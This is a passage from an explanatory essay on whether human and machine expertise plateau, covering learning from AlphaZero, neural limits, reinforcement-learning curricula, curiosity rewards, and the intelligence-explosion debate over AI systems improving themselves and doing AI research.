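Four leading grandmasters, who between them have held world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
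|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, so that it could later give up its queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move, but called the bishop move "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's line.

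Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. With four players and no control group, it can't rule out that the second set of puzzles was easier, or that the grandmasters had learned to look for strange moves. The researchers also chose ideas that seemed teachable, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), mentions that the grandmasters often noticed AlphaZero's move in the second test but decided against it. Old habits may have kept them from playing it.

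Some of the programs' play may be beyond human understanding. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, the journalist Michelle Kim reports that top players don't understand all of the programs' moves and haven't worked out the general principles behind them. One player describes learning from AI as developing a gut feeling. This could be a real limit on human understanding, or a temporary plateau, like the one before 2016, that will end when someone finds a better way to teach.

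### Why a brain can't simply be bigger

A limit set by anatomy would be harder to overcome with better teaching. *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 *Scientific American* article by the science journalist Douglas Fox, lays out the case for such a limit. Evolution could make a brain more capable by adding neurons, shrinking them, connecting them more densely or speeding up their signals. Each change has drawbacks that grow as the brain improves.

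Energy is one limit on the size of the human brain. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. If it doubled in size and used energy at the same rate per gram, a person would need about a fifth more energy at rest.

A bigger brain also needs longer wiring. Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons, and a signal takes longer to cross a wider brain. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but in axons without an insulating sheath, speed rises only with the square root of thickness. To double the speed, such an axon must be four times as thick, with sixteen times the volume for the same length. The extra wiring uses energy and pushes neurons further apart, which makes the wiring longer still. In many groups of mammals, larger brains also have larger neurons, so fewer fit into the same space. Primates largely avoid this problem,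 which is one reason a human brain can do more than a cow's brain scaled up to the same size.

Noise limits how far neurons can shrink. An axon fires when proteins in its membrane, called ion channels, open and let charged particles through. Sometimes a channel opens by chance. This makes no difference in a thick axon, but it can trigger a false signal in a very thin one. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons much thinner than a tenth of a micrometre would fire at random too often to be useful.

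These drawbacks make it plausible that brains of the human type have a ceiling. It is less certain that the ceiling is near, because the argument shows only that the drawbacks grow with each improvement, not that evolution has already made every improvement whose benefits outweigh them. The argument also concerns how good a brain can be when it is built, while Galton was talking about what a person can achieve with the brain they have, and the Go players improved without any change in the size of their neurons.

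### Ten bits a second

Human speed may also be capped. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist, for example, works at about this rate, producing about ten characters a second. Each character of ordinary English carries only about one bit because readers can guess most of what comes next. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026), Zheng and Meister reached their estimate by averaging activities including speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube.

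The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. Each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye delivers about 270 bits per second, for a total of roughly 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain somehow reduces this rate by a factor of about a hundred million before a person acts.

Psychologists had noticed something similar in the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes an experiment in which William Hick asked people to respond to one of several signals. Their reaction times rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, so each doubling of the options, or extra bit of information, added the same amount of time. Paul Fitts also found a roughly constant information rate for aimed movements.

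Critics have focused on what the figure leaves out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. If a typist hits a key harder or blinks between two letters, the text stays the same, so the rate does not change. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the figure also ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that the rate would be vastly higher if Zheng and Meister included them. His objection is fair if the claim is about everything the nervous system does, but weaker if it is about deliberate choices, which are what most expertise consists of.

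Muscles are probably not the bottleneck, since people seem to be slow even at tasks that require very little movement. If so, a brain connected directly to a computer would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, according to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*. Nobody has shown this in practice, though, and an interface might use brain signals that don't currently affect behaviour.

Even if the estimate is right, it limits how fast people can act, not how well. Choosing among 30 legal moves in chess produces at most about 5 bits of information. A beginner and a world champion who play at the same pace therefore produce information at the same rate, but the champion chooses better moves.

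A rate of 10 bits per second could limit how much a person learns in a lifetime. Someone learning at that rate for 16 hours a day would take in about 17 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes, in 80 years. Zheng and Meister's upper bound for the brain's storage is roughly 30,000 times as much, based on 10^14 connections between neurons at about 5 bits each. Both numbers are crude, and a violinist or a surgeon surely learns from sensory detail that the 10 bits exclude. But if they are even roughly right, a lifetime is far too short to fill the brain's storage.

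### Which limits would a machine share?

Much of what limits human expertise comes from our bodies and the way we live and learn. Fatigue, injury and old age limit how long an expert can practise, and food and skull size constrain the brain. Axons carry signals at no more than about 120 metres a second, compared with about 200 million in optical fibre. Every child who takes up Go has to start from the beginning, whereas engineers can copy a trained program in minutes. If human expertise plateaus for any of these reasons, that is not evidence that machines will level off at the same point.

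Other limits also apply to machines. Any physical computer needs energy, takes time to send signals between its parts, and becomes less reliable as its components shrink, although the quantities are very different from those in a brain. Some tasks also have a best possible performance. A person or program that already makes the optimal move in every chess endgame can't improve at endgames.

The Go professionals' problem is the one most likely to recur in machines. They practised hard in a tradition where most small departures made their play worse, and they had no stronger player to show them which departures were worth making. A learning program can get stuck in the same way if every small change it tries lowers its score. AlphaZero surpassed human play without a teacher, but it had a clear result at the end of every game. In medicine or scientific research, the result may take years and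 still be unclear.

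## Can a machine run out of motivation or challenge?

People often stop improving because they have no reason to continue, or because their work has become too easy to teach them anything. Both problems have counterparts in machines. Many programs learn only from tasks that they sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong, and these can run out. A program that chooses how to use its time may also determine that improving itself isn't worth the time.

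### Why half-solved tasks teach the most

Developers often train language models to reason with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In a simple version, the model attempts a problem several times, and a checker scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm compares each score with the average. If four of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the algorithm changes nothing. It also changes nothing if all eight fail, because they all score 0 even if some came closer than others.

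If the model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, call this variance "learnability". They argue that, for several common algorithms and under some simplifying assumptions, the improvement from one training step can't exceed the variance times a factor that depends on the model.

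One popular algorithm, GRPO, partly avoids this limit by dividing each attempt's score by the spread of the scores. It still learns nothing when all the scores are the same. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that G attempts include both successes and failures as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts have a 99 per cent chance of including both a success and a failure. That falls to 8 per cent if the model solves the problem 99 per cent of the time, and to less than 1 per cent if it solves it once in a thousand attempts.

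According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), progress per training step under GRPO is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), where p is the model's success rate, if the checker makes no mistakes. Progress at p = 0.99 is about 127 times slower than at p = 0.5. Close to mastery, the failure rate falls roughly with the inverse square of the number of steps, so cutting failures to a hundredth takes about ten times as many steps. This is a power law, like the power law of practice in people, but it applies to a single problem, and the model could still learn quickly from harder ones.

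Foster and colleagues tested a method that gives the model the problems with the highest variance. On a set of 8,000 school mathematics problems, it matched the best result of ordinary training in less than a third of the steps, and raised final accuracy on new problems from 53.2 to 55.9 per cent. Towards the end of training, the model was solving nearly 95 per cent of its training problems, and useful ones became hard to find. The training set had nearly run out of challenging problems, although the model still failed more than 40 per cent of the new ones.

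More challenge doesn't always help. Foster and colleagues found many problems that a model still solved only sometimes after a lot of this training, but further practice on them barely improved its performance. They suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, learned answers that didn't generalise, or forgotten old skills as it learned new ones. Psychologists consider similar explanations when a person stops improving despite hard practice.

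### An opponent that always keeps up

The online essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* asks why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero later did so, in 2017. It began with random moves and played millions of games against itself. A neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations usually found better ones. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger.

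Because AlphaZero played against itself, its opponent improved whenever it did. Leaving draws aside, each side won about half its games, so the result stayed about as uncertain as it could be. A human champion, by contrast, may have no equal to practise against. But self-play can't supply challenge forever in a game with a perfect strategy, because two perfect players would get the same result every time and learn nothing from it.

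Most intellectual work has no opponent, so researchers have looked for a substitute. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts asymmetric self-play, an idea from robotics in which one program proposes tasks and another tries to solve them. In the original version, the proposer earns a reward when the solver fails. That reward alone would encourage impossible tasks, which teach nothing, so later methods such as R-Zero reward the proposer for tasks at the edge of the solver's ability.

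*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a single language model to both set and solve puzzles. The model writes short computer programs and turns them into puzzles, such as working out a program's output or reconstructing a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to confirm that each puzzle is valid. No human needs to write the training tasks, although the model starts with what it learned from human text.

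### How far self-set tasks have gone

Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, show how much a fresh supply of problems can matter. They used software that generates puzzles with adjustable settings, such as the number of dice in a probability question. Their method keeps a list of settings at which the model succeeds only some of the time, and changes them slightly to find more. Other methods trained on a fixed list of settings.

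On the dice problems, the methods with a fixed list stopped improving after about 100 to 200 training steps, and the best reached 33.3 per cent accuracy. The new method was still improving at 500 steps and reached 71.8 per cent. A method that drew new settings at random reached only 23.4 per cent, so novelty alone wasn't enough. All the methods used a model of the same size, so the apparent plateau was due to the training problems rather than model size.

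The gains were smaller on other tasks. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, most of the improvement came on easier levels. On the hardest decimal arithmetic, no method did noticeably better than the others. These runs lasted only 200 steps, so they don't show where the model would have stopped improving. The method also needs software that can generate problems and check the answers by rule.

*Explorer-Zero* (2026) deals with tasks so long that the model never finishes them. Its proposer explores a simulated environment, combines several actions into a task, and records checkpoints. A solver earns part of the reward if it reaches some of the checkpoints, so failed attempts can receive different rewards. With small models and no human-written training tasks, the method beat the strongest competing self-play method by 18.67 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and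 by 7.23 on ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments. A model may therefore still learn from a task it cannot complete if the reward is detailed enough.

A task's value also depends on the skills it exercises, not only on its difficulty. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that two tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills, so it rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the solver in the same direction as a set of reference tasks. In its coding experiments, the reference tasks and their correct solutions come from outside the system, so the system does not decide entirely for itself what is worth learning.

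Several kinds of self-play stall after a few rounds. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), the model's average score on four tests rises over the first three rounds and then levels off through the sixth. The paper concludes that self-play can't improve a model indefinitely. That is a fair conclusion about the method it studies, which trains a model to imitate example answers and so has a target it can reach. It doesn't follow for a method that generates harder problems and checks the answers independently. *SPELL* (2025) mentions that when one model produces answers and a second scores them, and each helps train the other, the gains often end after a limited number of rounds.

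*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports a study that found that self-play collapses by default unless something filters the training data and something ties the reward to reality. A later section explains how training a model on its own output can make the model worse. The tie to reality is the important condition for the supply of challenge, because a task is useful only if something can tell good answers from bad ones.

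### When nothing can check the answers

A computer can check a program or a sum more easily than a medical opinion or a business plan. Some methods do without a checker by rewarding a model when its answers agree with each other. *Self-Questioning Language Models* does this for arithmetic, rewarding each answer that matches the model's most frequent one. *KnowRL* (2025) has a model invent tasks and judge several times whether it could do them, then rewards consistent judgements.

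Agreement among a model's answers is evidence of correctness only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60 per cent of the time and the right answer 40 per cent of the time. Rewarding the majority answer will train it to be wrong every time. All its attempts will then agree, so the variance of the reward will be zero and learning will stop. The rewards would be the same if the model had learned to answer correctly every time.

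Developers can ask people for help instead. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends reinforcement learning to more subjects by having an automatic judge compare each response with a reference answer written by an expert. The judge makes mistakes, and the model can only practise on questions that an expert has already answered. If a language model replaces the expert entirely, its competence as a judge limits the reward, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out. The judge may still be able to reward answers better than its own, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. But the solver will get no credit for improvements that the judge can't recognise.

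### Reward for learning itself

The variance p(1 − p) can also be high when there is nothing to learn. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin someone just flipped shows heads or tails. The model will be right about half the time, so the question will always look ideal for training, but practice can't help. Programs that seek out whatever they predict badly have the same weakness. They can spend forever watching a screen full of static, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

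The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a reward that avoids this. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he describes a program that records everything it observes and tries to compress the record, which means storing the same information in fewer bits. Whenever it learns a better way to do so, it earns a reward equal to

(bits needed by the old method) − (bits needed by the new method)

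Both methods must compress the same record. Otherwise, the program could earn a reward just by moving to a dark room, where there is little to describe.

Suppose the program makes three recordings of 1,000 bits each. The first is all zeros, which the program can already compress. The second is a series of coin flips, which it can't compress at all. The third repeats a ten-bit pattern that the program has not yet detected.

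| Recording | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A ten-bit pattern repeated 100 times | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |

The 40 bits contain the pattern and an instruction to repeat it 100 times. Once the program has learned this, the recording is as boring as the row of zeros, and the program has to find its next reward somewhere else. Schmidhuber thinks scientists work in a similar way. Newton's law of gravity compressed many observations of falling objects, and Einstein's theory compressed the deviations that Newton's law couldn't explain.

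A program with this motive runs out of reward when it can't find any more regularities, even if some remain. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which look random to a program that only counts how often digits follow one another, although a very short program can compute them all. A better learner could therefore find something interesting in data that a weaker one had dismissed as noise.

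The program must also choose what to study before it knows how much it will learn. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress can guide that choice. They consider explaining some data with increasingly complex models, and measure how much complexity has been added since the last improvement. Under two of their three assumptions about what kinds of data are common, each extra bit of complexity without an improvement roughly halves the chance of any later improvement, so after ten bits the chance is about one in a thousand, ignoring a smaller correction. Under the third, which favours data that short and fast programs can produce, the chance after ten bits is practically zero.

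Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore recommend working on whatever has produced progress most recently, other things being equal. That may be good advice on average, but professional Go hardly improved for 66 years before superhuman programs arrived, so a learner that followed this rule might have given up on the game just before its largest improvement.

### Is it worth improving?

Schmidhuber assumes that understanding the past better can only help a program achieve its goals, setting aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful. But even harmless learning takes time. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that self-improvement serves almost any goal, because a more capable agent is better at achieving its goals. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* suggests instead that if becoming more intelligent takes more resources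 than it is worth, a rational agent would do better to use the intelligence it has or to acquire something else, such as better sensors.

A simple model shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose an agent has 10 units of time and spends the first x units improving itself and the rest producing. If its output per unit of time grows as e^x, its total output is (10 − x)e^x, which is highest at x = 9. The agent should therefore spend nine-tenths of its time improving itself, and will produce about 8,100 units instead of the 10 it would produce with no improvement.

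Now suppose output per unit of time grows as (1 + x)^0.3, which resembles the power law of practice. The best x is then about 1.5, and total output is 11.2. The agent stops improving when it is about 1.3 times as productive as at first, although it could have more than doubled its productivity by continuing to the end. It stops because spending more time on improvement would reduce its total output, but an observer who saw it level off might conclude that it had reached a ceiling.

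Omohundro and Bostrom are right in both cases that the agent has a reason to improve, but that doesn't determine how much it should improve. For growth of the form (1 + x)^c, where x is the time spent on improvement and T is the total time available, the best x is (cT − 1)/(1 + c). If c is 0.3, an agent with fewer than about 3.3 units of time shouldn't improve at all. With 100 units, it should spend about 22 on improvement, and the best share stays below about 23 per cent however much time it has.

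The size of the task matters too. One reader of the essay imagines a program that needs a kilowatt of computing power and makes a machine 5 per cent more efficient. It would save energy overall only if the machine used more than 20 kilowatts, so it would be a waste in a robot vacuum cleaner but well worth running in a power station.

In the model, an agent also has to stop working to improve, which may not be true of software. With a thousand copies of a program, one can do research while the other 999 work, and all of them can adopt its improvements. If they do so immediately, and productivity still grows only as (1 + x)^0.3, average output per copy is about 16.6, compared with 11.2 for the agent working alone, and the research takes up just a thousandth of the available labour. Slow returns therefore give software much less reason to stop improving than they give a person.

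For most current AI systems, the companies that build them, rather than the systems themselves, decide how much to spend on improvement. A company that has to stay ahead of its rivals may pay for gains that would not be worthwhile for an agent on its own.

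## Is being good at a task the same as being good at improving?

An agent that has decided to improve itself must also be able to. Good's ultraintelligent machine has this ability by definition, but real systems are much better at some activities than at others, so a system that does excellent work may still be unable to improve itself. It might use a skill constantly without getting better at it, perform well at many tasks but learn slowly, or become more intelligent in general without becoming much better at designing AI.

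### Experience without improvement

Most studies of doctors find no improvement with experience, which suggests that using a skill is not enough to improve it. Choudhry and colleagues (2005), in *Systematic review*, collected 62 evaluations that compared doctors' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years in practice. In 32 of these, performance fell with experience on every outcome, and in another 13 it fell on some outcomes and showed no relation on the rest. Thirteen found no relation, two found that performance rose and then declined, and only two found an improvement without a later decline. The pattern hardly changed when the reviewers kept only the studies with the most objective measures.

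This doesn't show that treating patients makes doctors worse. A doctor who graduated thirty years ago learned the medicine of that time and may score badly against current guidelines without having forgotten anything. A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), describes the evidence as conflicting. But if ordinary practice reliably improved doctors' skills, more than a few of the evaluations should have found it.

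Chess players have ratings based on their results, which makes it easier to compare different uses of their time. In *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise* (2005), Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues asked two large groups of tournament players how long they had spent on various chess activities. Time spent on serious solitary study predicted skill better than anything else they measured, including tournament play. Grandmasters had spent about 5,000 hours on it in their first decade of serious chess, nearly five times as many as intermediate players.

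*The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the data for 377 of these players. Tournament play had a correlation of 0.43 with a player's peak rating, or about 18 per cent of the variance, but it explained only 0.6 per cent beyond what study and instruction already explained. Players who compete a lot also tend to study a lot, so much of the apparent benefit of competing may come from study. The data can't fully separate the two, because they were correlated and the players estimated their hours from memory.

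*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) avoids relying on players' memories by using time-stamped records of 44,213 players on the website Chess.com. The players spent more than 90 per cent of their time on games, but activities resembling deliberate practice had a 3.61-fold advantage in learning efficiency. If that means 3.61 times as much improvement per hour, someone who plays for nine hours and does exercises for one gets about 29 per cent of their improvement from the exercises and the rest from playing. Part of the difference may be due to the players, since those who choose to do exercises are probably keener to improve.

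A language model usually learns even less from its work than a chess player learns from a game. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These usually stay fixed once people start to use the model, so it answers its millionth question with the same weights as its first. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes such models as static because engineers have to retrain them.

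A model with fixed weights can still improve by using what it reads during a conversation, and developers can let it keep notes or build a library of tools. These improvements often stop early. Zhang and colleagues cite a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, with gains that level off after a few rounds. They also cite evidence that models without outside feedback can't reliably correct their own reasoning, and often perform worse after revising it. A company can train its next model on records of the current one's work, so use can lead to improvement, but only if someone carries out that separate training.

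### Performing well and learning well

Walsh calls his version of this objection the "meta-intelligence" argument and considers it one of the strongest against an intelligence explosion. He responds to Chalmers, who wrote that if people produce a human-level AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process, and so get a system above human level. Walsh sees no reason to expect this, because learning algorithms often reach a level of performance on a task that further adjustments don't seem to raise, and progress in the algorithms themselves has been slow and difficult. By 2016, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had made computers much better at recognising speech. People still had to improve deep learning themselves, because a better speech recogniser did nothing to improve it.

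Walsh's account of deep learning supports half of Chalmers's remark, though. Walsh attributes deep learning's success largely to bigger data sets and bigger networks, which extend the learning process. Developers might therefore get a system past human level without finding a better algorithm. They would have to keep supplying more data and computing power, and the machine's own ability would contribute nothing to the improvement.

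Walsh also points to human intelligence. Test designers rescale IQ tests to keep the average at 100. Without the rescaling, scores would have risen over the past century, but only slowly, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Walsh says raising your own IQ is still about as slow and painful as it was a century ago. People get better at a particular task much more easily than they get better at learning in general.

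The example shows that performance can rise for a long time without making further improvement easier. But people can't edit their brains or test a change on a copy, and few spend their careers trying to raise IQ scores. AI developers can change their programs freely, and many work full time on improving them.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied that a system superior to people in every domain would also be superior in AI research, and could then improve its successor up to whatever limit physics or theory sets. On this view, Walsh's speech recogniser is a poor example because it can't do research. Yampolskiy nevertheless called the objection "probably the strongest" of the six in Walsh's paper, because nobody knows whether intelligence can be improved in this way. His reply doesn't settle how fast the improvement would be. A machine could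 be better at AI research than any person and still make slow progress if the problems are hard enough.

In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) distinguish a system's problem-solving ability at time t, S(t), from the rate at which that ability is rising, S′(t). They argue that "intelligence" should mean the second, and describe four types of system. A B-type system has a fixed ability, like a conventional program. A P-type system improves towards an upper limit, as most machine learning algorithms do. A G-type system improves at a constant rate without limit, which is what they want from their own research project. In an R-type system, which they don't think anyone can build, both the ability and its rate of increase grow exponentially.

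The formulas in this table are only illustrations, but they show how misleading a single test of ability can be.

| Type | S(t) | t = 0 | t = 20 | t = 80 | t = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| P | 50(1 − e^(−t/10)) | 0 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| G | t | 0 | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| R | e^(t/20) | 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 403 |

Each type has the highest score at one of these times. At t = 20, the R-type system is the weakest of the four, although it will eventually be far ahead. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, the G-type system has r = 0 and the R-type has r = 1, so ability speeds up further improvement in the R-type system but not in the G-type. Walsh doubts this feedback.

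However, S′(t) is an imperfect measure of the capacity to learn, because it also depends on how much the system has left to learn. A program that already played perfect chess would have an S′ of zero at chess, but that doesn't seem like a good reason to call it unintelligent.

A fairer comparison would give different learners the same amount of practice. Burgoyne and colleagues came close to this when they adjusted for chess players' study, competition and instruction, and found that players who had started seriously at a younger age still reached somewhat higher peak ratings. They also cite a study by Gobet and Campitelli, in which about one in four players who started seriously before age 13 reached international level, compared with one in 55 who started later. A child may play worse than an adult beginner and still have far better prospects, though part of the child's advantage may come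 from ambitious parents or better teachers.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty think that improving the learning method itself is much harder than learning new skills. A person's basic mental mechanisms are mostly innate and change only slightly. Evolution can change them more, but it takes many generations, and a bad change often kills the individual. AI developers could try many designs and keep the best, but Wang, Liu and Dougherty expect this to take too much time and computing power in most cases. They hypothesize that learning ability has an upper bound not far above the human level, while skills can keep accumulating. Their main reason is that they have seen no solid evidence of a fundamentally better way to think.

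They also point out that a program doesn't become a better learner just because it can rewrite its own code. Lisp and Prolog programs have been able to do that for decades. Researchers call self-improvement weak when a system gets better within a fixed method, and strong when its capacity to improve also rises. Zhang and colleagues classify virtually all current language models and agents as weak self-improvers, including some that rewrite the code that controls them.

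### How the proportionality thesis could fail

Chalmers's argument requires the ability to design AI to rise at least in proportion to intelligence. Suppose people have an intelligence of 1 and can design a machine with an intelligence of 1.2. Suppose also that a machine of intelligence I can design one of intelligence

1.2 × I^q

where q expresses how closely design ability follows general intelligence. If q is 1, every machine is 20 per cent more intelligent than its maker, and the proportionality thesis holds. If q is less than 1, each successor is a smaller improvement than the last, and intelligence approaches the level at which a machine can only design its equal.

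| q | Intelligence after 20 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 28 | about 83 million |
| 1 | 38 | none |

At q = 0.5, the process is nearly over after a few rounds. At q = 0.99, the thesis is false, but intelligence still grows 28-fold in twenty rounds, and the ceiling is too high to matter much to Good's argument. Critics therefore need to show that q is well below 1, and nobody has measured q.

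A system's ability to design AI could rise more slowly than its general intelligence. If we measure intelligence by averaging performance over many tasks, a system could raise its average by getting better at law and translation without getting any better at design. Design also depends on experiments, computing power and other people's discoveries, which don't automatically increase when the designer becomes more intelligent. But developers could also concentrate on the skills that AI research needs, in which case design ability would rise faster than general intelligence and q would be above 1.

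Chollet went further in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and denied that an AI could design an AI greater than itself. He argued that no individual person could design an AI greater than themselves, because AI is built by a whole civilisation, using knowledge and tools that many people have accumulated. He also observed that people with very high IQs don't have proportionately exceptional achievements.

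In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks human brains are too similar to each other to show what greater intelligence could achieve. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't mean people can't. A large group also doesn't always outdo a single mind. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters.

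Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed human players, who had accumulated knowledge of the game over many generations. So the general claim that no single system can get further than civilisation is false. Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be an exception.

But AlphaGo Zero also illustrates Walsh's distinction. It became better at Go than any person without becoming able to design Go programs, and Yudkowsky himself didn't regard its rapid progress as self-improvement by an AI that designs AIs. One possible answer to his question is that researchers may need weeks and a lot of computing power to find out whether a new training method works. That would make AI design slower to master than Go, but not impossible.

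Yudkowsky also guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their experiments. He thinks giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed up progress by a factor of five at most. These numbers are guesses, but even one of the best-known defenders of the intelligence explosion expects a large improvement in one input to speed up progress by a much smaller factor.

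### Is there a threshold?

Design ability may also depend on intelligence in a way that no single value of q can describe. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) considers whether there is a threshold above which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this hypothetical ability "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, a machine that can run any program.

Many AI researchers had come to regard unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". For decades they had built programs that were supposed to improve themselves, but the programs stalled at a disappointingly low level. The two best-known, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, but they stalled too. Animals seem to have similar limits. Chimpanzees, for example, can learn a lot but will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee.

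Hall accepts this record, but doubts that we can learn anything from it about systems above the threshold. His best evidence is the scientific community, which seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn, even though individual scientists have limited memories, get set in their ways and eventually die. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. Hall suspects that the average person falls just below the threshold, since only about 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers. He concludes that AIs would need to reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, before unlimited self-improvement could begin, so he expects a slower takeoff than some writers have imagined.

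Science is weaker evidence than Hall suggests, because it has grown partly by recruiting more scientists and giving them better instruments. It could have advanced just as far without anyone becoming better at learning.

Hall thinks a community succeeds where individuals fail because its members have different biases, and one of them eventually has the right bias for the problem. Developers can copy an AI program thousands of times, but the copies would mostly share the same biases, so copying may not create such a community. Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Programming has since become one of the main uses of language models, which removes one of his reasons for expecting delay.

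Zhang and colleagues propose a more specific threshold, based on an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann. He argued that machines below a certain complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model would similarly need "introspection", the ability to simulate its own operation and decide what to change. They find only partial signs of this in current models.

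Their mathematical argument concerns systems that modify themselves completely and without help. A designer doesn't need detailed knowledge of itself to build a different kind of machine. People designed AlphaGo Zero without understanding how their own brains play Go. Yampolskiy notes that we have access to our DNA but still don't understand how it produces our intelligence.

It is hard to test whether a threshold exists. If every program so far has stalled, that could be because all of them were below the threshold or because there isn't one. Only a program that kept improving could show that Hall was right.

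### When AI systems do AI research

AI systems now do some of the work of designing their successors, so there is some direct evidence. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic reports a 52-fold speed-up on the task of making training code run faster. The figure is self-reported, and timing the code immediately shows whether a change has helped. The effect on research as a whole would be much smaller. If running such code took up half of a project's time, and everything else took as long as before, a 52-fold speed-up would make the project slightly less than twice as fast.

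Open-ended research requires more than writing code quickly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

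Two papers are a very small sample, and people may be hard to please when they judge another answer to their own question. But the judgement didn't come from the companies that made the models, and a lack of engineering skill doesn't explain the failure. The agents could carry out research, but they didn't produce results that experts in the subject would accept.

Something similar seems to happen in software development more widely. Independent researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Writing code may no longer be the slowest part of the work, if people still have to decide what to build and check that it works. The researchers didn't study AI development in particular, but a company that builds AI could have the same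 problem.

The most direct evidence about AI development is self-reported by Anthropic. In September 2026, the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Its own models made these ratings. Yet in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it found no sustained twofold acceleration.

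They are also compatible. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the researchers' time and now takes none. The remaining 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do work that used to take half of the researchers' time, and even that assumes they never have to check the results or wait for an experiment.

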